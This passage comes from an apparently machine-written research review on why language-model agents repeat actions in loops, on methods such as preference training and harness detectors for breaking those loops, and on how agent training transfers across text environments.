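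Across the models that Ziomek and colleagues tested, success rates were about one percentage point lower for each additional percentage point of games with a loop. This doesn't show that loops cause failure, because the same pattern would appear if, for any reason, games with loops were nearly always lost and games without them nearly always won. Lost games also usually last the full 30 clicks, which leaves far more room for a revisit than a game won in eight clicks.

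Training on single clicks helped mainly on easy games, where loops were rare. Ziomek and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, for choosing the link closest to the target, always from the starting page, so it was never trained to recover from a bad choice. Its success rate rose from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games but only from 1.3% to 4.6% on medium games, and it stayed at zero on hard games.

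Newer models have improved unevenly. Gemini 3.1 won 29% of hard games, up from 23% for Gemini 3, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 16%, slightly less than Opus 4.5. The benchmark's results do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

### Counting wasted laps

A stricter measure leaves out revisits that lead somewhere new. In *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing how agents improve during a task, a *cycle* $l_{ij}$ is a stretch of behaviour from step $i$ to step $j$ that ends in the state where it began and contains no smaller cycle. A cycle counts as a *loop* only if it exactly repeats the cycle immediately before it. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}}$ is the set of such repeats, the *loop ratio* is

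$$\text{LR} = \frac{\sum_{l_{ij} \in \mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}}} (j-i)}{\text{total actions}}.$$

In the ring of four rooms, an agent that walks clockwise for two laps makes eight moves. Only the second lap counts as a loop, so the agent's ratio is 4/8, or 50%. The agent with the loop rule takes the path A-B-C-D-A-D-C-exit and has a ratio of zero, even though it visits three rooms twice. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one, so walking into the same wall twice in a row also adds to the ratio.

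The results cover 17 models in five environments. Mistral-7B, a small model, spent 63.3% of its moves on loops in FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes in it. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent no more than 0.2% of their moves on loops in any environment. Larger models usually looped less than smaller ones from the same family, but there were exceptions. In FrozenLake, the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 spent 37.7% of its moves on loops, compared with 32.0% for the 4-billion-parameter version.

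A model that avoids loops in one environment may not avoid them in another. The open model gpt-oss-120b spent at most 1% of its actions on loops in three puzzles, but more than 9% in an online shop and in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In the puzzles, the agent can see the full state, whereas in the shop it has to find out what is there. (The near-zero ratio of Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't conflict with the 86% for its successor on hard Wikipedia games, because one figure is a share of moves that exactly repeat a lap, and the other is a share of games with any revisit at all.)

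### Why an agent repeats a call it can read

Chen and colleagues define loops for agents that use tools. Let $a_t$ be the call at step $t$ and $o_t$ its result, and let $\kappa$ be a function that removes differences in spacing and in the order of a call's arguments. Step $t$ is a *looping action* if

$$(\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_i), o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t.$$

A repeated call counts as a loop only if the result is also the same. An agent that pulls the lever, tries the locked exit again and finds it open has not looped. The definition is therefore close to the amended rule given at the beginning, which forbids repeating the same action in the same situation with the same information. But a program can check the definition only after the result comes back, whereas the agent has to predict beforehand that nothing will have changed.

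Most of the experiments use CodeGym, which turns programming puzzles into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked for an unvisited server and got the square (3, 0). It did not mark that server as visited, so it got the same answer when it later made the request twice more. The loop ended when the agent finally marked the server as visited.

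When a transcript grows too long for a model to process at once, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. Chen and colleagues did this whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, roughly three thousand words, and kept the six most recent messages in full. The *loop rate*, the share of tasks with at least one looping action, rose from 29.0% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The experiment is better evidence of how losing earlier details affects looping than of how often agents lose them, because current models can process far more than 4,096 tokens.

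A test of whether the model uses its record took 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before the model chose its next call. The model saw each history with and without the most recent completed call and its result. It repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record included it and in 48.8% when the record did not, so having the call in the record prevented most immediate repeats.

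The record does not reliably prevent repeats over a whole task. In 25.2% of runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. With a 3.3% risk per step, a run of 12 steps would contain a repeat about a third of the time, which is close to the 29.0% for agents that kept their full history and averaged about 12 steps. The record also has less influence as it gets older. For calls that the agent later repeated, the model made the same call again in 4.9% of samples taken immediately after the first call, and in 16.5% of samples taken at the point where the loop occurred.

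Even without special training, the model could partly tell a loop from a reasonable retry. Chen and colleagues also collected points where the same call had earlier returned different results, so retrying made sense. At these points, the model repeated the call in 51.7% of samples with the record in view. Better notes helped the agent less than one might expect, with loop rates still between 52.0% and 62.7% when summaries kept an explicit list of past actions or a warning about them.

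### Training on the agent's own repeats

Most methods for correcting an agent need somebody to supply the right action. Chen and colleagues instead take it from later in the same run. They let the agent work on training tasks and find each looping action $a_t$. They then look for the first later action that is neither a looping action nor the same call, and pair the two:

- $x$: the history just before the looping action;
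- $y^-$: the looping action, which training should make less likely;
- $y^+$: the later action, which training should make more likely.

In the server task, $y^-$ is the repeated search and $y^+$ is the call that marks the server as visited. If the agent never leaves the loop, the run yields no pair for that action. The procedure draws pairs from runs whether or not the agent eventually solved the task, and 82.6% of the 8,000 CodeGym pairs came from runs that failed.

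They trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Let $r(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to action $y$ after history $x$, divided by the probability that the original model gives to it. The loss for one pair can then be written as

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r(y^-)}{r(y^+)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.05. The loss falls as $y^+$ becomes more likely relative to $y^-$, compared with the original model. The DeepMind loop labels had taught maze agents only to recognise a loop, whereas this training acts directly on the response.

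Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on pairs made up of a looping action and a later action. On 300 new CodeGym tasks, the model's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, while its success rate hardly changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Both actions in each pair mattered. The loop rate was 37.7% when they trained the model only to imitate the later actions, and 36.1% when they kept the looping actions but replaced each later action with one from an unrelated pair. Training on pairs of random actions from the agent's runs did not help.

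Larger models gained more. The loop rate fell from 42.9% to 12.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 38.5% to 12.9% for Qwen3-32B, and the share of tasks solved rose by about seven percentage points for both.

### Escaping a loop or stopping early

An agent can most easily avoid repeating calls by making very few of them. After training, Qwen3-8B averaged 4.67 steps per task, down from 15.00. A higher learning rate cut its loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent averaged only 1.60 steps and its success rate dropped to 19.3%.

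Chen and colleagues examined what the trained model did at 250 points where the original agent had looped. It repeated the looping action 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%, but it chose the action that had originally broken the loop about a fifth of the time, no more often than before. Calls to "Done", which submits a final answer, increased the most, from 3.6% to 24.0%. According to the training logs, DPO made the looping actions far less likely but also made the better actions slightly less likely. So the model mainly learned which actions to avoid, and it often submitted a final answer instead.

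Shorter runs explain only part of the fall in the loop rate. The rate fell from 33.2% to 13.1% among runs of 6 to 10 steps, and from 69.1% to 29.2% among runs of 11 to 20 steps. These are reductions of about 60%, compared with almost 90% overall. Finishing early did not make the small model less accurate. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent answered within four steps on average, it was right 30.1% of the time, as often as the original agent was after 13 steps.

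That last result is also evidence about whether loops cause failure. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of runs with a loop and 68% of runs without one. If loops had caused much of that difference, removing most of them should have raised success noticeably. More likely, the small model tends to loop when it doesn't know how to solve the task, so stopping the loop saves time but doesn't help it find a solution. The larger models may have benefited because they could more often make good use of the steps they saved.

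Training also suppressed some repeats that were worth making. Repeated calls that returned new information fell from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%. Where a retry was reasonable, the model repeated the call in 36.1% of samples, down from 51.7%. It still distinguished loops from reasonable retries, repeating looping calls in only 8.3% of samples, but it had moved some way towards never repeating a call.

### Testing the trained agents elsewhere

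Chen and colleagues tested whether the change carried over to other environments. One policy, DeLoop, had trained only on CodeGym pairs, and another, DeLoop-Mix, on the same pairs plus 4,635 more from ALFWorld, ALFWorld tasks run in a different harness (Open-AgentRL), and Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line. Neither had trained on pairs from AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps; ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments; or BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research.

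The table shows percentages before and after training. The model is Qwen3-8B, except in the row marked 32B. The second column shows whether any of the policy's training pairs came from that environment.

| Test environment | Supplied pairs? | Policy | Loop rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | Yes | DeLoop | 57.3 → 6.1 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| CodeGym | Yes | DeLoop-Mix | 57.3 → 10.1 | 25.1 → 30.3 |
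| ALFWorld | Yes | DeLoop-Mix | 55.2 → 27.6 | 37.3 → 38.1 |
| Open-AgentRL | Yes | DeLoop-Mix | 79.0 → 73.5 | 43.9 → 45.5 |
| AppWorld | No | DeLoop-Mix | 73.7 → 40.9 | 7.0 → 5.8 |
| ScienceWorld | No | DeLoop-Mix | 96.5 → 83.5 | 3.5 → 1.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | No | DeLoop-Mix | 22.4 → 1.2 | Unchanged |
| BrowseComp-Plus | No | DeLoop | 22.4 → 6.4 | – |
| ALFWorld | No | DeLoop, 32B | 64.9 → 54.5 | 33.6 → 42.5 |

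On Terminal-Bench, Chen and colleagues counted useless repeats instead of tasks with loops. The policy trained only on CodeGym made 6.9 useless repeats per task, down from 16.6. They don't give its success rate.

Loops became less common in every environment, and it made no obvious difference whether the environment had supplied pairs. Outside CodeGym, the largest drop was in AppWorld, which had supplied none. Each environment uses its own test for repeats, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but a drop in all nine comparisons is good evidence that some of the learned behaviour transfers. Transfer is plausible because a repeated call looks the same in any transcript, whatever the tools are for.

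Gains in task success carried over much less. Success fell slightly in AppWorld and ScienceWorld, where the model had solved few tasks before training, and rose by 0.8 points in ALFWorld, or about one game out of 134. The exception is Qwen3-32B, which had trained only on CodeGym and solved about twelve more of the 134 ALFWorld games. This fits the earlier suggestion that a larger model has better alternatives once it stops repeating itself, though it is only one comparison.

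Loops may again have fallen partly because agents finish sooner. In AppWorld, the trained agent used about a fifth less text per task, which seems too little to explain why the loop rate fell by nearly half. Chen and colleagues don't compare runs of equal length outside CodeGym, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Transfer in the opposite direction was poor. Training the model only on pairs from the other environments left its loop rate on CodeGym at 55.3%, whereas training on 3,910 CodeGym pairs had cut it to 18.6%. Success on CodeGym did rise, from 25.1% to 31.3%. The model evidently also learns something about the calls and situations in which loops occur, because if it learned only "do not repeat a call that returned nothing new", pairs from any environment should have reduced the loops. Lessons from CodeGym seem to transfer better than lessons from household chores.

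### Leaving loop detection to the harness

A harness can look for loops without any training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common safeguards: a step limit, a check for repeated calls, and a check that something has changed recently. Its formula for repeated calls compares the calls but not their results, so it would also flag an agent that checks twice whether a download has finished. The stuck detector in OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, also compares results. Chen and colleagues say it responds when the same call has returned the same result four times in a row. That condition alone would miss an agent alternating between two towns, such as Rewari and Bawal.

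The simplest response to a detected loop is to block the repeated call. Chen and colleagues tested this on the original Qwen3-8B with a blocker that returned the earlier result and a warning instead of running the call again. The agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker, and its success rate was 25.3%. Reminding the model that it was stuck, or asking it to criticise its own behaviour first, also had little effect. Combining the blocker with the trained policy worked better. Repeated calls got through in only 1.3% of tasks and the success rate was 27.7%, though that figure comes from one run.

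A reminder can work well if the right response is obvious. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for analysing genetic data that tended to repeat a tool call after it had finished its analysis. The harness detected the repetition and prompted the model to write its summary. This reminder fired 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases. In CodeGym, by contrast, a stuck agent usually still has a puzzle to solve, and a reminder to "try something else" doesn't specify what to try.

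Adding randomness is another crude remedy. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave language models a mechanical puzzle box with four interlocking parts that had to be moved in the right order. In a simulated version, they sometimes told GPT-4o, a fairly old model, the opposite of what its last move had done. With accurate reports, it solved 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved nearly three times as many and repeated sequences of moves less often. It did worse again when more of the reports were false. The agent of Ameloot and Van den Bussche escapes loops by drawing a new action at random, and false reports may have had a similar effect by breaking up the pattern the model was following. There were only 30 trials at each noise level, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

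More randomness doesn't always reduce loops, though. When Chen and colleagues made Qwen3-8B choose its words more randomly in CodeGym, its loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%. Its success rate also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%. With 300 tasks, that increase might be chance, but it is a further sign that fewer loops and better results don't always go together.

### Calling in a stronger model

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that breaking a loop and making progress are different problems. Its main agent, Jev, is a fast, inexpensive model that scores a list of permitted actions and picks one without writing out its reasoning. Jev is good at single choices but often gets stuck on long tasks. In MapReader, a text game of navigation and retrieval, it solved all 36 tasks in which it didn't repeat itself and only 3 of the 64 in which it did.

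Yu and colleagues count how often Jev has taken each action in each situation. A situation consists of what Jev can observe, the facts it has confirmed and the actions available, so trying a door again after unlocking it doesn't count as a repeat. If Jev proposes an action that it has already taken twice in the same situation, the harness stops it and hands control to a language model for two actions. Jev then continues from there.

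In one household task, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. When it proposed to examine the microwave for a third time in the same situation, the harness intervened. The language model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev then finished the task. Without this intervention, Jev used up all 100 steps.

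Yu and colleagues compared this with simply making Jev take its next-best action whenever it would have repeated itself. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and its last two columns are averages over seven language models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.

| Environment | Jev alone | Jev, repeats blocked | Jev with brief help | Language model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
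| ALFWorld | 77.6 | 88.8 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| MapReader | 39.0 | 62.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Cooking game | 54.0 | 66.0 | 84.1 | 94.3 |

Blocking repeats helped Jev considerably, much more than it had helped Qwen3-8B in CodeGym. Jev's second choice was apparently often good enough. But in MapReader, blocking still left 38% of the tasks unsolved, even though it cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42. With control handed to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent made 282 excess repeats but solved 97% of the tasks, so an evaluation that counted only loops would have wrongly ranked blocking as the better method.

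The timing of the help also seems to matter. In a separate comparison on MapReader, the harness called a language model at random moments, for about the same total number of actions. The agent solved 74% of the tasks with this random help, compared with 99% when loops triggered the help. However, the random helper took only one action at a time, while the loop-triggered helper took two in a row, which may explain part of the difference.

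The same rule, with the same settings, also worked with five other fast models. They solved between 0% and 85.1% of ALFWorld tasks alone, and between 93.3% and 97.0% with the language model's help. This improvement is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because a poor fast model sends so many requests to the language model that the language model plays most of the game. One fast model, Laya, went from solving no MapReader tasks to solving 88%, but its runs used slightly more requests than having the language model play every game from start to finish.

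Waiting for a repeat makes sense only if earlier mistakes can still be corrected. That assumption fails in the cooking game, where an agent can ruin an ingredient it needs with a single action. GPT-6-Astra won all 100 games when it made every decision, but only 83 when it waited for Jev to get stuck. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev, and none involved running out of steps.

### A loop breaker written in code

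In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, write a loop detector as part of a program that plays the Atari game Breakout. In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Codex had to write the program without training a neural network. An early version returned the ball reliably but stalled at 387 points because the ball had settled into a repeating path that no longer hit any bricks.

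Codex looked at a recording, identified the problem and added a rule to break the loop. If the program has gone a long time without scoring, it shifts the point where it expects the ball to land, first to one side, then the other, then by half as much each way. The paddle then hits the ball slightly off-centre and sends it on a new path. The score rose to 507, and further changes brought it to 864, the maximum. One of those changes cancels the shift late in the game as the ball approaches the paddle, because the shift was making the program miss.

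This rule detects a loop by the lack of points, without having to recognise a repeated state, so it is easy to move to a new way of observing the game. The first version of the program read the positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. Codex later replaced that part with code that finds them in the image and kept the rest of the controller, including the loop breaker. The new version scored 310 at first and reached 864 after seven games, once Codex had adjusted when the shift is cancelled.

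The code separates recognizing a loop from responding to it, so a programmer can replace one and keep the other, which is harder to do in a trained network. The transfer was narrow, though, because only the source of the observations changed, while the ball, paddle and bricks behaved as before. In another game, a long time without points might mean that the agent is stuck, or only that the next reward is far away.

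## Language-model agents trained in one environment and tested in others, 2025 and 2026

The DeLoop experiments trained models on hand-selected kinds of action, penalising useless repeats. Most training of language-model agents is less specific. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. The model may learn routines, such as rewording a search that found nothing, that could also help with new tools and tasks. Several groups have tested this by rewarding a model in one environment and scoring it in others.

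### Five environments, one at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used five text environments:

- WebShop, where the agent searches an online shop and clicks through pages to buy an item that fits a description;
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine;
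- TextCraft, where it makes Minecraft items by collecting ingredients and combining them;
- ALFWorld, the game of household chores;
- BabyAI, where it moves around a grid of rooms to reach or pick up objects.

They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five, with eight attempts at each test task. The table shows the change in score (out of 100) for the 3B model, followed by the 7B model.

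| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Score before) | 15.3 / 28.6 | 23.7 / 31.2 | 14.5 / 33.6 | 13.2 / 26.6 | 61.8 / 67.0 |
| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
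| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 |

Training raised scores in the training environment by an average of 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model, and in unseen environments by an average of 3.32 and 3.44 points. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 unseen cases, so some transfer is likely. Changes of a point or two are weak evidence, because the BabyAI test has only 90 tasks and a second training run might give different results.

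Transfer to harder tasks in the same environment was much stronger. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Results also depended on the test environment. The 7B model improved in BabyAI whichever environment it had trained in, but training in environments other than SearchQA never changed its SearchQA score by more than about two points. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft require less background knowledge, while SearchQA and ALFWorld give little feedback and accept only strictly valid actions. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which doesn't help an agent work out what it did wrong.

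### When a habit stops helping

The largest gain in an unseen environment, 18.5 points, came from training the 7B model in SearchQA and testing it in WebShop. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the search bar and got irrelevant products. The trained model searched for the key details and found the right item. Searching for key details carries over because the search engines in both environments respond better to a few well-chosen words.

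An agent trained in ALFWorld had no such routine when tested in SearchQA. In one case, its first search failed and it kept sending nearly identical searches, which returned the same results. The agent trained in SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its searches more specific and recovered. A loop detector that compares exact calls could miss the first agent's loop, because a slightly reworded search is a different call.

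The largest loss came from training the 7B model in BabyAI, which cut its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and could no longer choose valid actions well without it.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. The 3B model had the same training, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The 7B model also improved in TextCraft, which provides no list either and checks actions more strictly than WebShop. One could test the explanation directly by removing the list from BabyAI during training and checking whether the WebShop score still dropped.

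Training in an environment seems to protect a model's performance there when it later trains in another. When the 7B model trained in WebShop and then in BabyAI, the BabyAI training barely changed its WebShop score, from 86.5 to 86.4. When it had trained first in TextCraft instead, and never in WebShop, the BabyAI training lowered its WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

The order of training also affected the model's performance in environments it had not yet been trained in. The 7B model scored 40.6 in TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's fuller feedback makes it a better environment to start with.

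### Adding irrelevant detail

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training in one environment usually lowered performance in others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in WebShop, ALFWorld, a one-box version of Sokoban written as coordinates, or ScienceWorld. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so they prepared two starting models. One was briefly trained on rewards in WebShop. The other learned from expert demonstrations in ScienceWorld and from its own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld.

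Of the 18 scores they report for unseen environments, 16 were lower after reward training than before. These results may differ from the mostly positive ones above because the two studies used different models, and because the starting models here had already practised some of the test environments. Part of the loss may therefore be forgetting. For example, the starting model that had practised WebShop scored 34.4% there before reward training in Sokoban and 15.0% after.

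Liu and colleagues identified two properties of the training environment that were associated with smaller losses. They measured *state information richness* by the average length of an observation and *planning complexity* by the average number of steps in an attempt. Models trained in ScienceWorld and Sokoban, which were high or fairly high on both, best preserved their performance in other environments. WebShop had long observations but needed less planning. Models trained in ALFWorld, where observations were about half as long as in the rest, did worst. Resemblance to the test environment seemed to matter less. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld involve similar manipulations of objects, but a model trained in Sokoban did better in ScienceWorld than one trained in ALFWorld.

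With only four environments, many other properties would produce the same ranking, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. The planning measure is also hard to interpret because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps. If the starting model succeeded about as often in these runs as in the main tests, its successful attempts took about 7 steps in Sokoban and 13 or 14 in ALFWorld. Sokoban would then rank above ALFWorld because the model failed more often in Sokoban, even though its solutions there were shorter.

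To test the effect of longer observations, the researchers added irrelevant text to about half of the training attempts. They left the task, actions and reward unchanged. In a household task, the extra text might mention that the wall is blue. The table shows success rates for the starting model with demonstrations. In each pair, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with added text.

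| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

One possible reason irrelevant text helps is that it makes shortcuts less reliable. Suppose an agent has learned to act on the last object mentioned in an observation, because that is usually the one it needs in training. If half of its attempts now contain a random sentence about a wall, this shortcut earns less reward. Looking for the object named in the task still works as well as before, so training should favour that rule instead. A model that memorised whole observations would also do worse, since the same situation now appears in many wordings. The shifting coordinates in the blind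 agents' houses may have similarly discouraged memorising routes.

The extra text can't remove every misleading cue. If mugs are always in cupboards during training, adding a sentence about the wall doesn't make the rule "look in cupboards for mugs" any less reliable there, much as adding new levels to CoinRun didn't make "run right" less reliable.

Across both starting models, the added text raised 11 of 15 scores in unseen environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. Ordinary training had lowered these scores by 6.8 points on average, and the added text recovered 2.8 of those points. Fourteen of the 15 scores were still below those of the starting model, so the method mostly reduced the losses from ordinary training.

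This is better causal evidence than the comparison of four environments, because Liu and colleagues changed one thing about the same environment and repeated each run three times. It supports the claim that adding such text reduces the losses, but it is weaker evidence about why. The text makes observations both longer and more varied, and adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would help separate these effects. Liu and colleagues also don't measure whether the agents relied less on surface cues. One of their suggested additions is a monitor in an ALFWorld room showing a random WebShop page. If agents trained on such text, some of their improvement in WebShop could come from having seen its pages.

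Written reasoning during training also made a large difference. After training in ALFWorld, the model with demonstrations solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it reasoned step by step before acting, but only 1.0% if it trained and acted without reasoning. Liu and colleagues think that a model acting without reasoning learns shallow patterns that work only in its training environment. The 1.0% success rate could also mean that the model no longer produced usable WebShop commands. Reasoning did not always help, as the other starting model solved more Sokoban puzzles after training in WebShop without reasoning (17.8%) than with it (12.8%).

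### Learning from earlier attempts

All of this training treats each attempt separately, whereas RL² rewarded an agent for its results over successive attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied that idea to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a method called LaMer.

The model gets up to three attempts at the same task, always from the same starting position. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next, and can read it during the next attempt. If $g^{(m)}$ is the reward from attempt $m$, training credits attempt $n$ with

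$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{m-n} g^{(m)},$$

where $\gamma$ is usually 0.6. A failed attempt can therefore earn credit for a later success. Jiang and colleagues also train the reflections on the reward from the next attempt, so the model can learn which kinds of advice are useful.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts by agents trained with LaMer and with the strongest of four ordinary reward-training methods. Both methods used the same number of training attempts.

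| Environment | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

In MineSweeper, LaMer was less successful on the first attempt but far more successful by the third. Its training objective makes this worthwhile. Let $p_k$ be the share of tasks solved within $k$ attempts, and count each success as 1. Since attempts stop after a success, the average value of a strategy from the first attempt is

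$$p_1 + \gamma(p_2-p_1) + \gamma^2(p_3-p_2).$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$, this gives 0.54 for the ordinary agent and 0.60 for LaMer. If only the first attempt counted, the values would be 0.52 and 0.44, so training would favor the ordinary agent.

The second attempt uses the same board, so an agent can do better just by remembering where the mines were. The experiment doesn't show how the agent would use its experience on a different board. Reflections seem to help more than a record of past moves. In Sokoban, the agent solved 56.4% of puzzles when it could read only its reflections, and 34.8% when it could read only its past moves.

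The LaMer agent also did better on some tasks it had not trained on. After training on four kinds of ALFWorld chore, it solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved placing two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for an agent trained the ordinary way. The environment and its commands were the same as in training. Jiang and colleagues don't separate first attempts from later ones in this test, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning from failure.

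*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varies the tasks within each environment. In its version of FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid with holes using four actions called A, B, C and D. The letters stand for up, down, left and right in an order that changes from one environment to the next. The agent isn't told the order, but it can learn it by moving, write it down, and use the note on the next map. If an agent starts with holes on three sides, its first move is fatal 75% of the time, so even a perfect agent can't be sure of solving the first map.

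Researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on sequences of four maps and rewarded each note it wrote according to how it did on the maps that followed. Success on the first map rose from 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. Before training, the model did 10 points better on the fourth map than on the first, and afterwards it did 31 points better. It learned something closer to a routine of finding out what the buttons do and writing it down than to a fixed route. The routine works even when the meaning of "left" changes, which would make a fixed route fail.

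The trained model also improved in two unseen environments, a game of combining elements by unknown recipes and a simulated computer terminal. In the terminal, the agent did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones across a sequence of different tasks, so its average gain can't have come from its notes. Chen, Shi and colleagues think the tasks were too loosely related for notes to help, and that the agent may have become better at using feedback within a task. They say the cause needs further investigation.

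Notes can also hurt a model's performance before it has learned to use them. In another route-finding task, each square of a grid has a hidden cost, and the agent learns the costs near its path after each trip. The untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 did better on its first trip than on later trips, when it had a partial map and its own notes to read. After training, it did better on later trips.

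### Learning instructions for improvement

In Lou, Chen and colleagues' *Meta-TTL* (2026), one language model plays a game several times, and a second model rewrites its instructions between attempts. Training improves only the written guidance that tells the second model how to rewrite them, not the model's weights. A program proposes new versions of the guidance based on past attempts and keeps those that lead to more improvement on a set of validation tasks.

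To reward improvement, the score gives later attempts more weight. If an agent earns $J_k$ on attempt $k$ out of a possible $J_{\max}$, its score over $K$ attempts is

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k J_k}{J_{\max}\sum_{k=1}^{K} k}.$$

With six attempts, an agent that succeeds fully only on the last scores 6/21, or 0.29, while one that succeeds only on the first scores 1/21, or 0.05.

Lou and colleagues developed the guidance on some tasks and tested it on others of the same broad type. The fairest comparison is with the same two models using the original guidance.

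| Unseen test | Original guidance | Learned guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Three text adventure games | 0.286 | 0.414 |
| Two websites | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| Telecom customer service | 0.433 | 0.583 |

The learned guidance can be read directly, unlike the weights of a network. Two of its lines mention no particular game. One reads, "If prohibited behavior repeats, diagnose guidance-compliance failure rather than repeating the same advice." This resembles the rule against walking in circles, but it applies to the adviser. The other is to keep the best strategy found so far and try uncertain moves where failure would do little harm.

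Lou and colleagues also tried GEPA, an existing method for improving prompts, with a smaller second model. GEPA's prompts contained many facts about the training games. They scored 0.152 on those games and 0.198 on unseen ones, compared with 0.164 and 0.232 for the guidance from Meta-TTL. The facts may have taken the place of more general advice, although the two methods also choose between candidate prompts differently.

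### New routines, old habits and better formatting

A model can score higher in an unseen environment for at least three reasons. It may have learned a new routine, started more often using a routine it knew from its original training on text, or become better at writing valid commands and using its tools. The third improvement is useful, but it is little evidence about heuristics such as leaving a dead end.

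Learning the command format probably explains some of the largest gains within an environment. The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop, but reached 34.4% after 20 training steps. It seems more likely to have learned how to operate the shop in that time than how to judge products. Counting invalid commands before and after training would help check this, as would testing the original and trained models with a harness that corrects small errors in their commands.

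Better commands don't explain the improvement from one attempt to the next as easily, because they should help on the first attempt too. LaMer's success rate in WebShop rose by 21 points between the first attempt and the third, compared with 2 points for ordinary training, although LaMer started lower. The growing gap between the first and fourth FrozenLake maps is similar evidence. Both agents had learned something about using experience, although the model might already have had this habit.

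Several studies count such habits in a model's written reasoning. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) lists six, including *verification* (checking an intermediate result) and *backtracking* (noticing a dead end and trying another method). *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) uses GPT-4o to label them in answers to maths problems. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts four such behaviours both under different prompts and after training. If a prompt alone makes a model backtrack more, the model could already backtrack without the training.

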